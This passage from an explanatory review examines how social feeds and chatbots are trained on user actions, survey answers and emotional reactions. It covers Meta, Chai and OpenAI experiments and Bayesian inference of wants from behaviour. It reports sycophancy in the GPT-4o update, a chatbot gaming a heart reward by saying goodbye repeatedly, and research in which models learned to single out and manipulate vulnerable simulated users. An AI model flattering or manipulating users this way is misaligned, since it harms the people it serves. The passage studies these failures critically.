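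Judging the feed by signs of feeling would not have given a clear answer either. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked tweets to make people happier and less angry, since platforms test whether their rankings bring users back. Instead, readers felt more of all four emotions in the survey: anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. A machine would therefore have rated the feed well if it learned only from smiles and badly if it learned only from scowls.

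### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build another feed for each person. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets 1 if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't want more, and kept the ten with the highest scores. The tweets in this feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than those in Twitter's ranking, and people's feelings after reading them differed in the same way. The feed was also less partisan and less hostile.

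This ranking had its own drawback. It was less partisan almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the reader's opponents. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side than Twitter's selection did, but about as much towards the other side. People's feelings about either side did not differ significantly between the two feeds. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. But this made the designers' judgement about what people ought to see part of the ranking, alongside what people had asked for.

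The experiment may make stated preferences look worse than they are. Twitter's engagement ranking had selected about half the tweets in the pool, and people might have welcomed polite tweets from their opponents if the pool had contained any. Nobody used the new feed for a week, so we don't know whether people would have found it dull. The participants came from an online site for paid tasks and were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

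For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, about their values, such as tradition, caring and security, in the autumn of 2024. They used a language model to label the values expressed in the posts available to those users. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that X's ranking favoured among those posts had an average correlation of −0.15 with the users' own values.

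Follows and the reactions that the ranking learns from are all voluntary, so the kind of action seems to matter a great deal. Likes and reposts also matched people's values. Replies matched them poorly, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, perhaps because people reply to posts to argue with them. In the ranking code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply can count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. At that weight, a post with a 2 per cent chance of a reply scores as much as one with a 54 per cent chance of a like.

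Replies are a plausible explanation, but Epstein and colleagues did not test it by changing the ranking. They recorded only 961 reactions, from 149 people. If 6.8 per cent of these were replies, the share they give for reactions in general, there were about 65. The mismatch was also much stronger for Democrats, at −0.23, than for Republicans, at −0.04. In a second sample, the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

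### Which question to ask

A company that decides to ask its users still has to choose a question. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) explores this choice through an invented conversation among executives at a company called Gamaface, whose product suggests to three billion people what to do next.

One executive trusts behaviour and wants to add only an occasional question about whether users are doing what they most want to do at that moment. Another wants to minimise the regret people feel when they review a record of what they did. A third, the company's ethicist, replies that regret is an imperfect guide because someone might have regretted the alternative even more. She would rather rely on what older and more experienced users found worthwhile, or on experts each user picks. The first executive thinks it is disrespectful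 to override what people want now in favour of an ideal they might have chosen in a calmer mood.

His objection also applies to Kleinberg and colleagues' model, because they decided in advance that the reflective part is the real user. A woman who watches videos until midnight may say at the time that she is doing exactly what she wants, and the next morning that she isn't glad she did. The model counts only the second answer. Most people would probably agree with that in her case, but the executive could fairly ask why what she says when tired the next morning should override what she said while enjoying herself.

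Platforms ask users about both wants and feelings. "Do you want to see more posts like this?" asks for a stated preference, which a person can have without feeling anything. "How satisfied are you?" is closer to an affective signal. Small changes in wording can also affect the answers. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had often found large differences between answers to whether a post makes the user angry and whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get any answer other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, which may explain why YouTube once offered five choices that ran from "not good" through "good" and "very good" to "absolutely outstanding".

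Companies can also choose a survey question to get the answer they want. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform could try different wordings until it found a harmless-looking question whose answers justified a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have said that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers agreed with its other measures of misinformation. The company had already chosen to reduce misinformation, which may well have been a good aim, before it surveyed anyone.

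### Training on the answers

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual items in their rankings. Few users see a survey about any given post, so the platform trains a model on the answers to predict how everyone else would have responded. The ranking program then gives the predicted answer, such as whether a user would say the post was worth her time, its own weight alongside other predictions.

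Predictions of users' survey answers are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4 per cent of the variation in answers. That may be enough to improve a feed on average over millions of posts, but it is a poor guide to whether one person will be glad to have seen one video. Engagement data are far more plentiful, so a ranking program that combines them with survey predictions will tend to follow engagement unless the company gives the survey predictions a large weight.

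One advantage of surveys over clicks is that the platform can show them to a random sample of users, whereas a small minority accounts for most clicks and comments. But the users who answer may not be representative of those asked. Suppose half the viewers of a video are satisfied, and 4 per cent of the satisfied viewers answer the survey, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Two-thirds of the answers will then be favourable. Cunningham and colleagues give no response rates, so it is hard to judge how serious this problem is in practice.

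Meta asks randomly chosen users of Facebook Reels, its short-video feed, "How well does this video match your interests?", and they answer on a five-point scale, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). A model trained on the answers helps to rank videos. Meta claims in *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) that this increased engagement, retention and satisfaction. According to Meta figures reported by Social Media Today, its recommendations matched users' true interests 48.3 per cent of the time before the surveys and more than 70 per cent afterwards.

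These are a company's claims about its own product, and "true interests" presumably means people's survey answers. The survey question is also narrow. A person with an eating disorder might truthfully say that a diet video matches her interests very well.

### What happens over months

Whether a change to a feed appears to raise or lower engagement can depend on how long the platform waits before measuring it. Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer of its quality measures, such as those that push down clickbait. After a month, these users were more active on most metrics and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. Similarly, when YouTube demoted sensational videos, viewing time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but had recovered and was rising after three months.

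Both results fit Kleinberg and colleagues' account, in which users respond to moreish content at first and later use the product less. They also give some support to defenders of behavioural signals, who can argue that the companies only measured behaviour too soon. However, most experiments that decide whether a platform adopts a change last one or two weeks, so a company that relied on them would have kept the clickbait.

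Changes to rankings have little effect on broader measures of feeling. Cunningham and colleagues report that these changes typically shift well-being and similar outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change meant to encourage meaningful interactions, and found no difference in general well-being. A company that tried to train a feed directly on its users' happiness would therefore learn very little from each experiment. Answers to questions about particular experiences are more sensitive to changes to a product. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of people comparing themselves unfavourably with others fell by 2 per cent, although well-being did not change.

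The small effects don't prove that feeds don't affect people's lives. These experiments change individual users' feeds while everyone else keeps posting to suit the old ranking. If the whole platform stopped rewarding angry posts, people might write fewer of them.

In a two-month field experiment, researchers compared three feeds and surveyed participants every week (Northwestern University, 2026). One feed maximised predicted engagement and another showed the newest posts first. The third demoted people who post constantly and posts likely to be toxic, and promoted posts likely to start a constructive conversation. People using the third feed saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before. The researchers chose what to demote and used the surveys only to check how people felt about the result, so the feed was not trained to produce favourable answers.

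Users could also say what they want by changing their settings, but on most platforms no more than a few per cent do. Rare actions can still be informative. Facebook trained a model to predict when people would click the small cross that hides a post, and used its predictions to rank their feeds. Survey reports that posts were worth the user's time rose by 3.3 per cent, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8 to 10 per cent.

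Settings that people leave alone are much harder to interpret. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, later made public in a court case, only 0.72 per cent of people hid their like counts when they had to turn the feature on, but 35 per cent left it on when it was on by default. A machine that treated the setting as a deliberate choice would conclude from the first figure that almost nobody wants to hide like counts, and from the second that about a third of people do.

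## Training chatbots on what users do and how they react

A social media company can only rank existing posts, but a chatbot can write whatever is most likely to please its user. The companies that train chatbots also record both behavioural and affective signals in the same conversation. These signals can conflict, because some replies make a user more likely to tap a heart but less likely to send another message.

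### Predicting what a user will do next

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on its apps. Between early 2024 and spring 2025, Nie and colleagues trained 15 versions of the language model behind these characters to get people to use the characters more. For each reply, they tried to predict five things: whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, give the reply a "love" emoji, give it a thumbs up, give it a thumbs down, or write a comment about it. They took a written comment as a sign that the reply needed improvement.

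A separate classifier predicts each signal. It takes the conversation and the reply, and produces a probability p that the signal will occur. In training, its penalty for each recorded reply is

−log(p) if the signal occurred, or −log(1 − p) if it did not

If the classifier gives a 70 per cent chance that the user will continue, its penalty is 0.36 when she does and 1.20 when she doesn't. Training minimises the average penalty, which pushes the predicted probabilities towards how often the signal occurs.

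But Nie and colleagues found data from users too noisy, so the main training signal came from paid annotators. The annotators picked the more engaging of two replies, and another model learned to predict their choices. By December 2024, that model predicted about 75 per cent of the choices correctly when the annotators had read a finished conversation, and 65 per cent when they had chatted with the character themselves.

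Of the five user signals, the final method used only continuation and thumbs up to help choose training examples. A model wrote several replies to the same message, and a program kept the one with the highest score if it passed a threshold. The next version then trained on these replies. Nie and colleagues say these two signals performed consistently, but don't report how well the "love" classifier did.

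They decided against using any of the five as a direct reward, mostly because of problems with the thumbs up. Users often ignore a clarifying question and give the thumbs up to the final answer, so the classifier favours long answers over questions. They also tend to give it at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night, so the classifier favours flattery. Thumbs up are also more common in some kinds of conversation than in others. If romantic role-play gets them five times as often as requests for pictures, a classifier can predict them fairly well by recognising romance, without learning which replies are good.

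These faults matter less when a program only picks from a handful of replies that an existing model has written. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the model to raise its score, so the model can end up producing replies that no earlier version would have written and that the classifier was not trained on.

### What Meta's tests measured

Meta tested each new version on randomly chosen users for seven days. It measured engagement breadth, the average share of days on which a user engaged with the characters, and engagement depth, the average amount of use among people who used them at all. The largest gain in breadth was 8.8 per cent, which would raise an average of 2 days out of 7 to about 2.2. The largest gain in depth was 19.4 per cent.

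Depth can rise without anyone using the product more. Suppose ten people each send 2 messages a week and another ten each send 20, for an average of 11. If a new version drives away everyone in the first group, depth rises to 20 but breadth falls, which is a good reason to measure both.

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions they released to the public as improvements, although the first of the seven produced changes too small to distinguish from zero. Version 12 was the exception. The model trained on annotators' choices scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time in users' conversations, but only 43.7 per cent in conversations from internal testing. Depth fell by 2.9 per cent and breadth hardly changed. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had optimised the score too hard, and set a limit of 65 per cent for later versions.

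The evidence for that limit is weak. The paper says later versions stayed within it, but by its own figures version 14 scored 68.1 per cent and had the largest gain in breadth of any version. The wide gap between the two scores for version 12 looks like a better warning sign. The predictions of continuation and thumbs up gave little warning, since their scores trended upwards from version 7 to version 12.

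The tests measured only use. Nie and colleagues describe a product meant for entertainment, social connection and well-being, but report no measure of well-being. A week is also a short test, since Facebook's users took far longer to turn away from a feed with more clickbait.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Another team at Meta had already tried rewarding a chatbot for getting "love" reactions (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Users of Meta AI, the company's general assistant, can press and hold a reply to give it this reaction, but only about one reply in a thousand gets one. The team trained a classifier on a million examples, a tenth of them with "love" reactions, to predict which replies would get one.

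They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the assistant in the second week. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of replies with hearts went with 8 per cent higher odds of staying, compared with 5 per cent for the same rise in thumbs up. The classifier also seemed reliable. Across ten earlier models, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in the rate of hearts, although none of those models had been trained to get hearts.

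Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the assistant. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and differed only in the weight they gave to predicted hearts. Users sent each version at least a million messages.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
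| Unsafe replies to adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. The gain in hearts was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version that wasn't, and the one that gave hearts more weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. The assistant learned to end conversations because people often use a heart to close a good one. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to get a heart.

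Rewarding a chatbot when users continue the conversation would encourage the opposite behavior from rewarding it for hearts. Answering "hello" with a warm farewell might get a heart, but it is unlikely to get another message. Ending every reply with a question will probably bring more messages and fewer hearts, but neither habit has much to do with whether the chatbot has helped the user.

The link between hearts and staying also implied a much smaller gain in retention than it seemed to. A 28 per cent increase takes the rate of hearts from 0.1 per cent of replies to 0.128 per cent. If more hearts caused people to stay, that rise would improve their odds of staying by about 0.02 per cent. But the link may not be causal, because people who already like an assistant are more likely both to give hearts and to come back. Han and colleagues do not report whether users in the test came back more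 often.

They consider the smaller weight a reasonable compromise, and it may be, since helpfulness fell by only about 4 per cent and plenty of people like a cheerful assistant. But the gain in hearts is uncertain, with a range from about 1 to 19 per cent. The classifier was also poor at telling true answers from false ones and marked down refusals even when refusing was right, so the separate rewards for helpfulness and safety had to make up for both faults.

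Another problem is that the classifier counts every reply without a heart as a negative example, although most people who like a reply don't tap anything. Statistical corrections for missing feedback can help, but they require assumptions about who doesn't give it.

### Longer conversations or returning users

Chai, a company whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, tried learning from users' actions. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) labelled millions of replies automatically. One label recorded whether the user kept writing after the reply, and another recorded whether she pressed a button to make the chatbot try again. They trained a small model to predict each label, then had the chatbot write four replies to every message and send the one with the highest score.

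They compared three of these models with a chatbot that had none, each with its own group of new users, for thirty days:

| The model predicts that the user will | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for another try | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations the most was the least effective at bringing people back. Both labels record voluntary actions by similar users in the same app, so knowing that a signal is behavioural isn't enough to judge how good it is. Users who ask for another try are judging one particular reply, much like Facebook users who click the cross to hide a post. A user may continue because she enjoyed the reply, but she may also be correcting a misunderstanding or finding it hard to stop. Whether she continues also depends on the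 speed of the app, since adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3 per cent.

Chai also asked users to rate 5 per cent of replies. They gave the top rating of four stars 84 per cent of the time, and a model trained to predict four stars lengthened conversations by only about 1 per cent, which could be due to chance. Models trained to predict at least two stars or at least three stars lengthened them by about 9 and 10 per cent respectively, so avoiding bad replies apparently increased engagement more than seeking perfect ones.

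These figures come from a company reporting on its own product, and the paper still has the letter X in place of some numbers. The gap in retention between the first two labels is about twice its margin of error, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Returning after a month is also still a form of engagement, and people may do it because the chatbot has made their evenings better or because they have stopped making other plans.

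### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure of training on user feedback came in April 2025, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, updated its GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

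The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Among other changes, it also altered how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and brought in more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also thought the user ratings had probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

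An example with invented numbers shows how changes that are harmless on their own can add up. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' approval gives the honest reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.8. The honest reply scores higher overall as long as approval has less than a quarter of the total weight. If one change gives approval 15 per cent of the weight, the honest reply still scores higher, by 0.755 to 0.715. If a second change raises that to 30 per cent, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.73 to 0.71.

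The thumbs ratings were therefore one cause among several, and OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates their effects. The case does show that both kinds of signal can miss a problem. Before release, OpenAI tested the new model with a small number of users and measured their thumbs ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used it. The results suggested that these users liked the model, but some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage, and it released the model based on the users' results.

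OpenAI admitted in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help only if people eventually notice the harm flattery has done them. A woman who quits her job because a chatbot praised her business plan may notice within a year, but a man whose chatbot encouraged him to think badly of his brother may never notice, and may stay grateful for its support.

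Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that people complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and again when a later version seemed cold. A person can reasonably want warmth without wanting to hear that every idea is good, so it would be too simple to conclude that users wanted the wrong thing. A thumbs up covers the whole reply, so it doesn't show whether the user liked the warmth or the praise.

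### Users who are easy to manipulate

An average over all users can also hide what a chatbot does to a few of them. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models with reinforcement learning to get approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them, and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

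Rewarding a chatbot for user approval favours manipulating vulnerable users while answering everyone else honestly. Suppose that 2 per cent of users are vulnerable and that honest replies please half of each group, while manipulative replies please 90 per cent of vulnerable users but only 10 per cent of the others. A chatbot then gets approval 11.6 per cent of the time if it manipulates everybody, 50 per cent if it manipulates nobody, and 50.8 per cent if it manipulates only the vulnerable. An inspector who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no vulnerable users, and therefore no manipulation.

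These experiments used simulated users whose reactions depended on how the simulation was designed, so they don't measure how many real people are vulnerable or how easily a commercial chatbot would find them. They do show that a model can learn to treat people differently without being instructed to.

Rewarding actions instead of approval would leave the same incentive in place, but the chatbot would look for different people. If it is rewarded when a conversation continues, the users who find it hardest to stop produce the most reward. Anderson and colleagues cite a news report about a man whose speculative late-night chat with an assistant turned into days of almost continuous use. The assistant kept assuring him that he was making progress, while he slept and ate less and less. This is one journalist's account of one user, and it doesn't show how the company trained the assistant. But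 a classifier based on whether users continue within ten minutes would have counted those days as a long run of successes.

### Complaints in chat logs

Most users never tap a feedback button, but they do say what is wrong. Someone who has asked for a chart might write, "Could you label the y-axis?" Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for such remarks in two public collections of conversations. People in WildChat mostly used a free chatbot for everyday tasks, while those in LMSYS were mainly testing chatbots against each other.

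Researchers read 109 conversations and labelled every message after the first. Feedback was common, especially later in a conversation, and nearly all of it was negative. People rephrased their request, pointed out a mistake, explained how to correct it or asked for something that was missing.

The praise was also hard to trust for reasons other than politeness about failures. In LMSYS, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average, and many came from people who were trying to talk the chatbot into doing something harmful and praised it when it went along. A company that rewarded every praised reply would therefore reward some of the chatbot's worst ones. Praise was better evidence of a good reply in WildChat, where it followed unusually clear and demanding requests, which suggests that those users were pleased with good work.

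A company would need a program to find feedback in millions of conversations, and this is hard. When Liu and colleagues had a language model label whole conversations, it found only 36 per cent of the feedback, and 39 per cent of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

To learn from the complaints, they then gave a stronger model the original request, the unsatisfactory reply and the user's complaint, and had it write a better reply for training. For comparison, the same model answered the request from scratch, without seeing the complaint. Training on the complaints improved performance on a test of short questions but not on a test of longer, more complex ones.

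One reason is probably that many complaints add a new request. In the comparison of replies from LMSYS, an automatic judge given the complaint preferred the reply based on it only 48 per cent of the time, and a judge given only the original request preferred it 19 per cent of the time. If someone asks for a chart and then complains that the y-axis has no label, a model trained on that complaint learns what that person wanted, which other people may not want. Complaints still contain much more information than a thumbs down, because the user explains what went wrong. They seem most useful for repairing the conversation in which they occur.

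### Whether users end up better off

None of these signals shows whether people's lives improve when they use a chatbot. A few trials have measured this more directly, and their results do not all agree.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a week-long study in which people talked to a chatbot every day and rated their loneliness before and after. They were less lonely after each session. They were also significantly less lonely than a comparison group on four of the seven days, and the chatbot helped more than they had predicted. But the analysis included only people who completed all seven days, so it would leave out anyone who gave up because the conversations didn't help.

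*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found no such benefit over three weeks. One group talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day while the other played word games. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or effects on their relationships. Both results could be right, because a conversation may relieve loneliness for a while without making someone less lonely weeks later.

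The chatbot users in the three-week trial reported a stronger desire to connect with other people after one and two weeks. This could mean that the conversations had encouraged them to see their friends, or that talking to a chatbot had not satisfied their need for human company. The feeling alone therefore doesn't show whether a chatbot should be trained to produce more of it.

Their actions were even less informative. People in both groups did their daily task on about 6.6 days a week, but they had agreed to do so for a study. A log of daily use would have made the chatbot and the word games look equally valuable.

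*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a larger trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For 28 days, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, exchanging more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, an engaging voice or a neutral voice, and to have personal conversations, non-personal conversations or conversations on any topic they chose. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the researchers registered their questions in advance and measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

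This design is well suited to testing whether a chatbot's voice or the topic of conversation affects loneliness. It is less suited to testing the effect of heavy use, because participants chose how long to continue after the first five minutes. Heavy use may make people lonely, but lonely people may also use chatbots more. Companies face the same problem with chat logs, where nothing is assigned at random. To measure the effect of heavier use, researchers would have to vary the amount of use themselves, as they did when they paid people to leave Facebook.

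Anderson and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily took a chatbot's personal advice, but their well-being did not improve as a result. Following advice usually takes more effort than sending another message. Anyone who learned from actions would therefore normally count it as strong approval when a person changed part of her life on a chatbot's recommendation, even if, as in this study, the advice did no measurable good.

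Someone who favors learning values from actions could reply that good advice often leaves general well-being unchanged. A person who asks how to word a difficult letter may get exactly the help she wanted and be no happier a month later. So the finding doesn't prove the advice was bad, though this reply is less convincing for people who asked because they wanted to feel better.

Agreeable advice may also do harm that its recipient doesn't see. Cheng and colleagues (2026), cited by Anderson and colleagues, found that sycophantic models made people more dependent on them and less inclined to act for the good of others. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) reviews similar evidence that flattery makes people less aware of their own responsibility in a quarrel and less willing to repair the relationship. After a row with her sister, a user might thank the chatbot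 for its support, give it a heart and come back the next evening to talk about the row again, but the data would not include her sister's view.

Denton and colleagues attribute such effects only partly to training, and they cite evidence that companion chatbots can help people who already have some friends. Their main complaint is that a chatbot's benefits are immediate and easy to record, while many of its harms build up slowly. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive with AI at first but gradually lost expertise. Ratings collected in the first month would have missed most of that decline.

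Waiting a year may give better evidence, but that evidence is hard to link to particular replies. If someone exchanges 300 messages with a chatbot in a month and then reports feeling worse, the report doesn't show which replies were to blame, if any. Heart reactions and further messages are much easier to train on because they arrive within minutes and can be matched to a particular reply.

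## Using actions and feelings together

People act before they know how things will turn out and react afterwards, so an action is mostly evidence of what the person expected to get, while a reaction is mostly evidence of how the outcome compared with what she wanted or expected. A program that ranks a feed ignores this difference when it gives replies, hearts and survey answers each a weight and adds up the results. An observer who sees both the action and the reaction can sometimes work out what neither would show alone.

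### A disappointed face over an open box

Suppose a woman picks one of two closed boxes, opens it, finds tea and looks disappointed. She may have wanted tea or coffee, and she may have thought this box held tea or coffee. An observer starts by treating the four combinations as equally likely.

In an example with invented numbers, people pick a box 90 per cent of the time if they think it holds the drink they want, and 10 per cent of the time if they think it doesn't. They look disappointed 80 per cent of the time when they get the wrong drink, and 10 per cent of the time when they get the right one.

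| What she wanted and expected | At the start | After she picks the box | After she looks disappointed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted tea, expected tea | 25% | 45% | 10% |
| Wanted coffee, expected coffee | 25% | 45% | 80% |
| Wanted tea, expected coffee | 25% | 5% | 1% |
| Wanted coffee, expected tea | 25% | 5% | 9% |

Judging by her choice alone, she is equally likely to have wanted tea or coffee. If somebody had handed her the box without letting her choose, an observer could infer from her face with 89 per cent probability that she wanted coffee, but could not tell what she had expected. From her choice and her face together, the observer can be fairly confident that she wanted coffee and thought she was getting it. A shop that knew this would know to fix the label on the box as well as to offer her coffee.

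Two faulty signals help most when their errors are unrelated. If an action and a reaction each point to the right answer 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated, an answer they agree on is right about 84 per cent of the time. If they always go wrong together, the figure stays at 70 per cent. Fred, who mistook cut glass for a diamond, held false beliefs both when he chose the box and when he enjoyed its contents, so his smile could not reveal the mistake in his choice.

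### How people combine the two

Ong and colleagues, following earlier researchers, call reasoning backwards from someone's emotion to her beliefs and desires "reverse appraisal". Wu, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, add the person's actions and express the whole inference with Bayes' rule:

P(B, D | A, O, R₀, R₁) ∝ P(R₁ | B, D, A, O) × P(R₀ | B, D, A) × P(A | B, D) × P(B, D)

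B is what the person believes, D is what she wants, A is her action and O is the outcome. R₀ is her reaction while she is still expecting an outcome, and R₁ is her reaction once she knows it. The last term is how plausible each combination of belief and desire was at the start. The other terms are how likely she would be to act and react as she did if she had that belief and desire. When the observer has no action or early reaction, the matching term is left out.

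To test the formula, the researchers told people about Grace, whose co-worker John may have been on a plane that crashed. Grace wants John either to live or to die, and believes either that he was on that plane or that he took a safe one. In another story, she finds white powder at a chemical factory, believes it is either sugar or poison, and puts it in John's coffee. Participants learned whether John lived, saw photographs of Grace's face, and rated the four combinations of belief and desire. Separate groups provided the numbers for the formula by judging, for example, how plausible a happy face would be if Grace wanted John to live and he did.

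In the plane story, when people saw only a photograph of Grace after the news, they could infer what she wanted but usually not what she had believed. When they also saw her face before the news, they could infer both. For instance, if her expression changed from happy to unhappy, they concluded that her belief had been false.

In the factory story, one photograph was enough if Grace's action fit her wants and beliefs. People who saw her looking pleased that John had lived concluded that she had thought the powder was sugar. But they still tended to conclude this when a photograph showed how Grace would look if she wanted John to live and believed she was giving him poison, as she might at gunpoint. Even with both photographs, people clearly favoured the right answer in only one of the four versions where her action didn't fit her wants and beliefs.

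Wu and colleagues point out that coercion, addiction and compulsion create this kind of mismatch. If a machine assumed as strongly as these participants did that people act on their wants, it could discount the unhappy face of someone acting compulsively.

The formula's answers matched people's ratings closely. The table gives the correlations, including those for versions of the formula without the reactions or without the action:

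| Experiment | Full formula | Without reactions | Without the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane, one reaction | 0.95 | 0.15 | – |
| Plane, two reactions | 0.95 | 0.11 | – |
| Plane, two reactions, simpler faces | 0.95 | 0.09 | – |
| Factory, one reaction | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Factory, two reactions | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.89 |

This doesn't show that faces are more informative than actions. Grace did the same thing in every version of the factory story while her expression varied, so her expression could account for more of the differences between versions. In the last experiment, the difference between the full formula and the one without the action could also be due to chance.

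Like the walker in Evans and colleagues' experiment, Grace had no real wants to check the inferences against. The formula also used people's assumptions about how wants cause expressions, and real expressions follow wants much less reliably than people assume. If people looked disappointed only 20 per cent of the time when they got the wrong drink, instead of 80 per cent, the woman's disappointed face over the tea would make it 67 per cent likely that she wanted coffee, instead of 89 per cent.

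Observers can also use what they have inferred about someone's preferences and beliefs to predict how she will feel. The model in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* does this for game players' reactions to the result. A machine could use such predictions to check its inferences. If it expects a customer to be pleased with a purchase and she is upset, it has probably misjudged what she wanted or what she thought she was buying.

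### Users who give no feedback

Commercial systems seldom have anything like a photograph of the user before and after each event. They have logs in which most reactions are missing, like the hearts that Meta AI's users seldom gave. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to correct for this, using a log of chatbot replies and whether the user copied each one. They assume that

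Y = Y* × T

Y is 1 if the user copied the reply, Y* is 1 if she liked it, and T is 1 if she was disposed to give feedback. She liked every reply she copied. If she didn't copy a reply, she may have disliked it, or she may have liked it but had no use for a copy.

One neural network estimates the probability that a user liked a reply, and another estimates the probability that she was inclined to act. For each reply the user didn't copy, the program uses both estimates to calculate how likely each explanation is. It then trains the networks on those probabilities and repeats the process.

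Suppose the networks estimate that a factual answer has a 70 per cent chance of pleasing the user, and that she would copy an answer she liked 80 per cent of the time. If she doesn't copy it, the probability that she liked it falls to 0.14 / 0.44, or about 32 per cent. In casual conversation, where she might copy only 5 per cent of the replies she liked, not copying one lowers the probability only from 70 per cent to about 69.

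The researchers simulated users by hiding some of the ratings in three datasets of rated replies. Their method explained 31, 52 and 79 per cent of the variation in the true ratings, compared with 12, 15 and 55 per cent for a model that treated missing ratings as dislike. The best of the other corrections they tried explained 28, 48 and 75 per cent. Chatbots trained on the corrected rewards also scored higher on three safety tests, with another language model as the judge.

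The correction helped most when feedback was rare, but even in the rarest case reported, simulated users gave feedback on one in ten of the replies they liked. Users of Meta AI gave hearts to about one reply in a thousand, so a company would be using the method well outside the range of these tests.

A more basic difficulty is that the copying rate reveals only the product of the two probabilities. If users copy a kind of reply 7 per cent of the time, 70 per cent may like it and 10 per cent of those copy it, or 10 per cent may like it and 70 per cent of those copy it. Both explanations fit the log equally well. Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased, but only if the program has already estimated the probability of each explanation correctly. They also assume that a copy always means approval, although someone might copy a terrible answer to show a friend.

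### Predicting a rating from behaviour

A company could ask some users whether they liked the reply to find out which account is right, then train a program to predict what the others would have said. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* for AI overviews, the summaries that search engines generate and show above ordinary results.

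Researchers have traditionally treated a stay of more than 30 seconds on a search result as a sign that the user was satisfied. When the result appears below an AI overview, the same stay might mean that the overview left something out, or that it made the user curious about a related topic. Interpreting the stay therefore requires knowing what she was looking for and had already read. The program's inputs are her query, the overview, the text of the results she saw or clicked, how long she spent on them, and any new query she typed.

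A language model first interprets each action and marks it as a sign of satisfaction, dissatisfaction or neither. It then predicts the rating she would give the overview, from 1 to 5. During training, it received a reward of

1 − |predicted rating − actual rating| / 4

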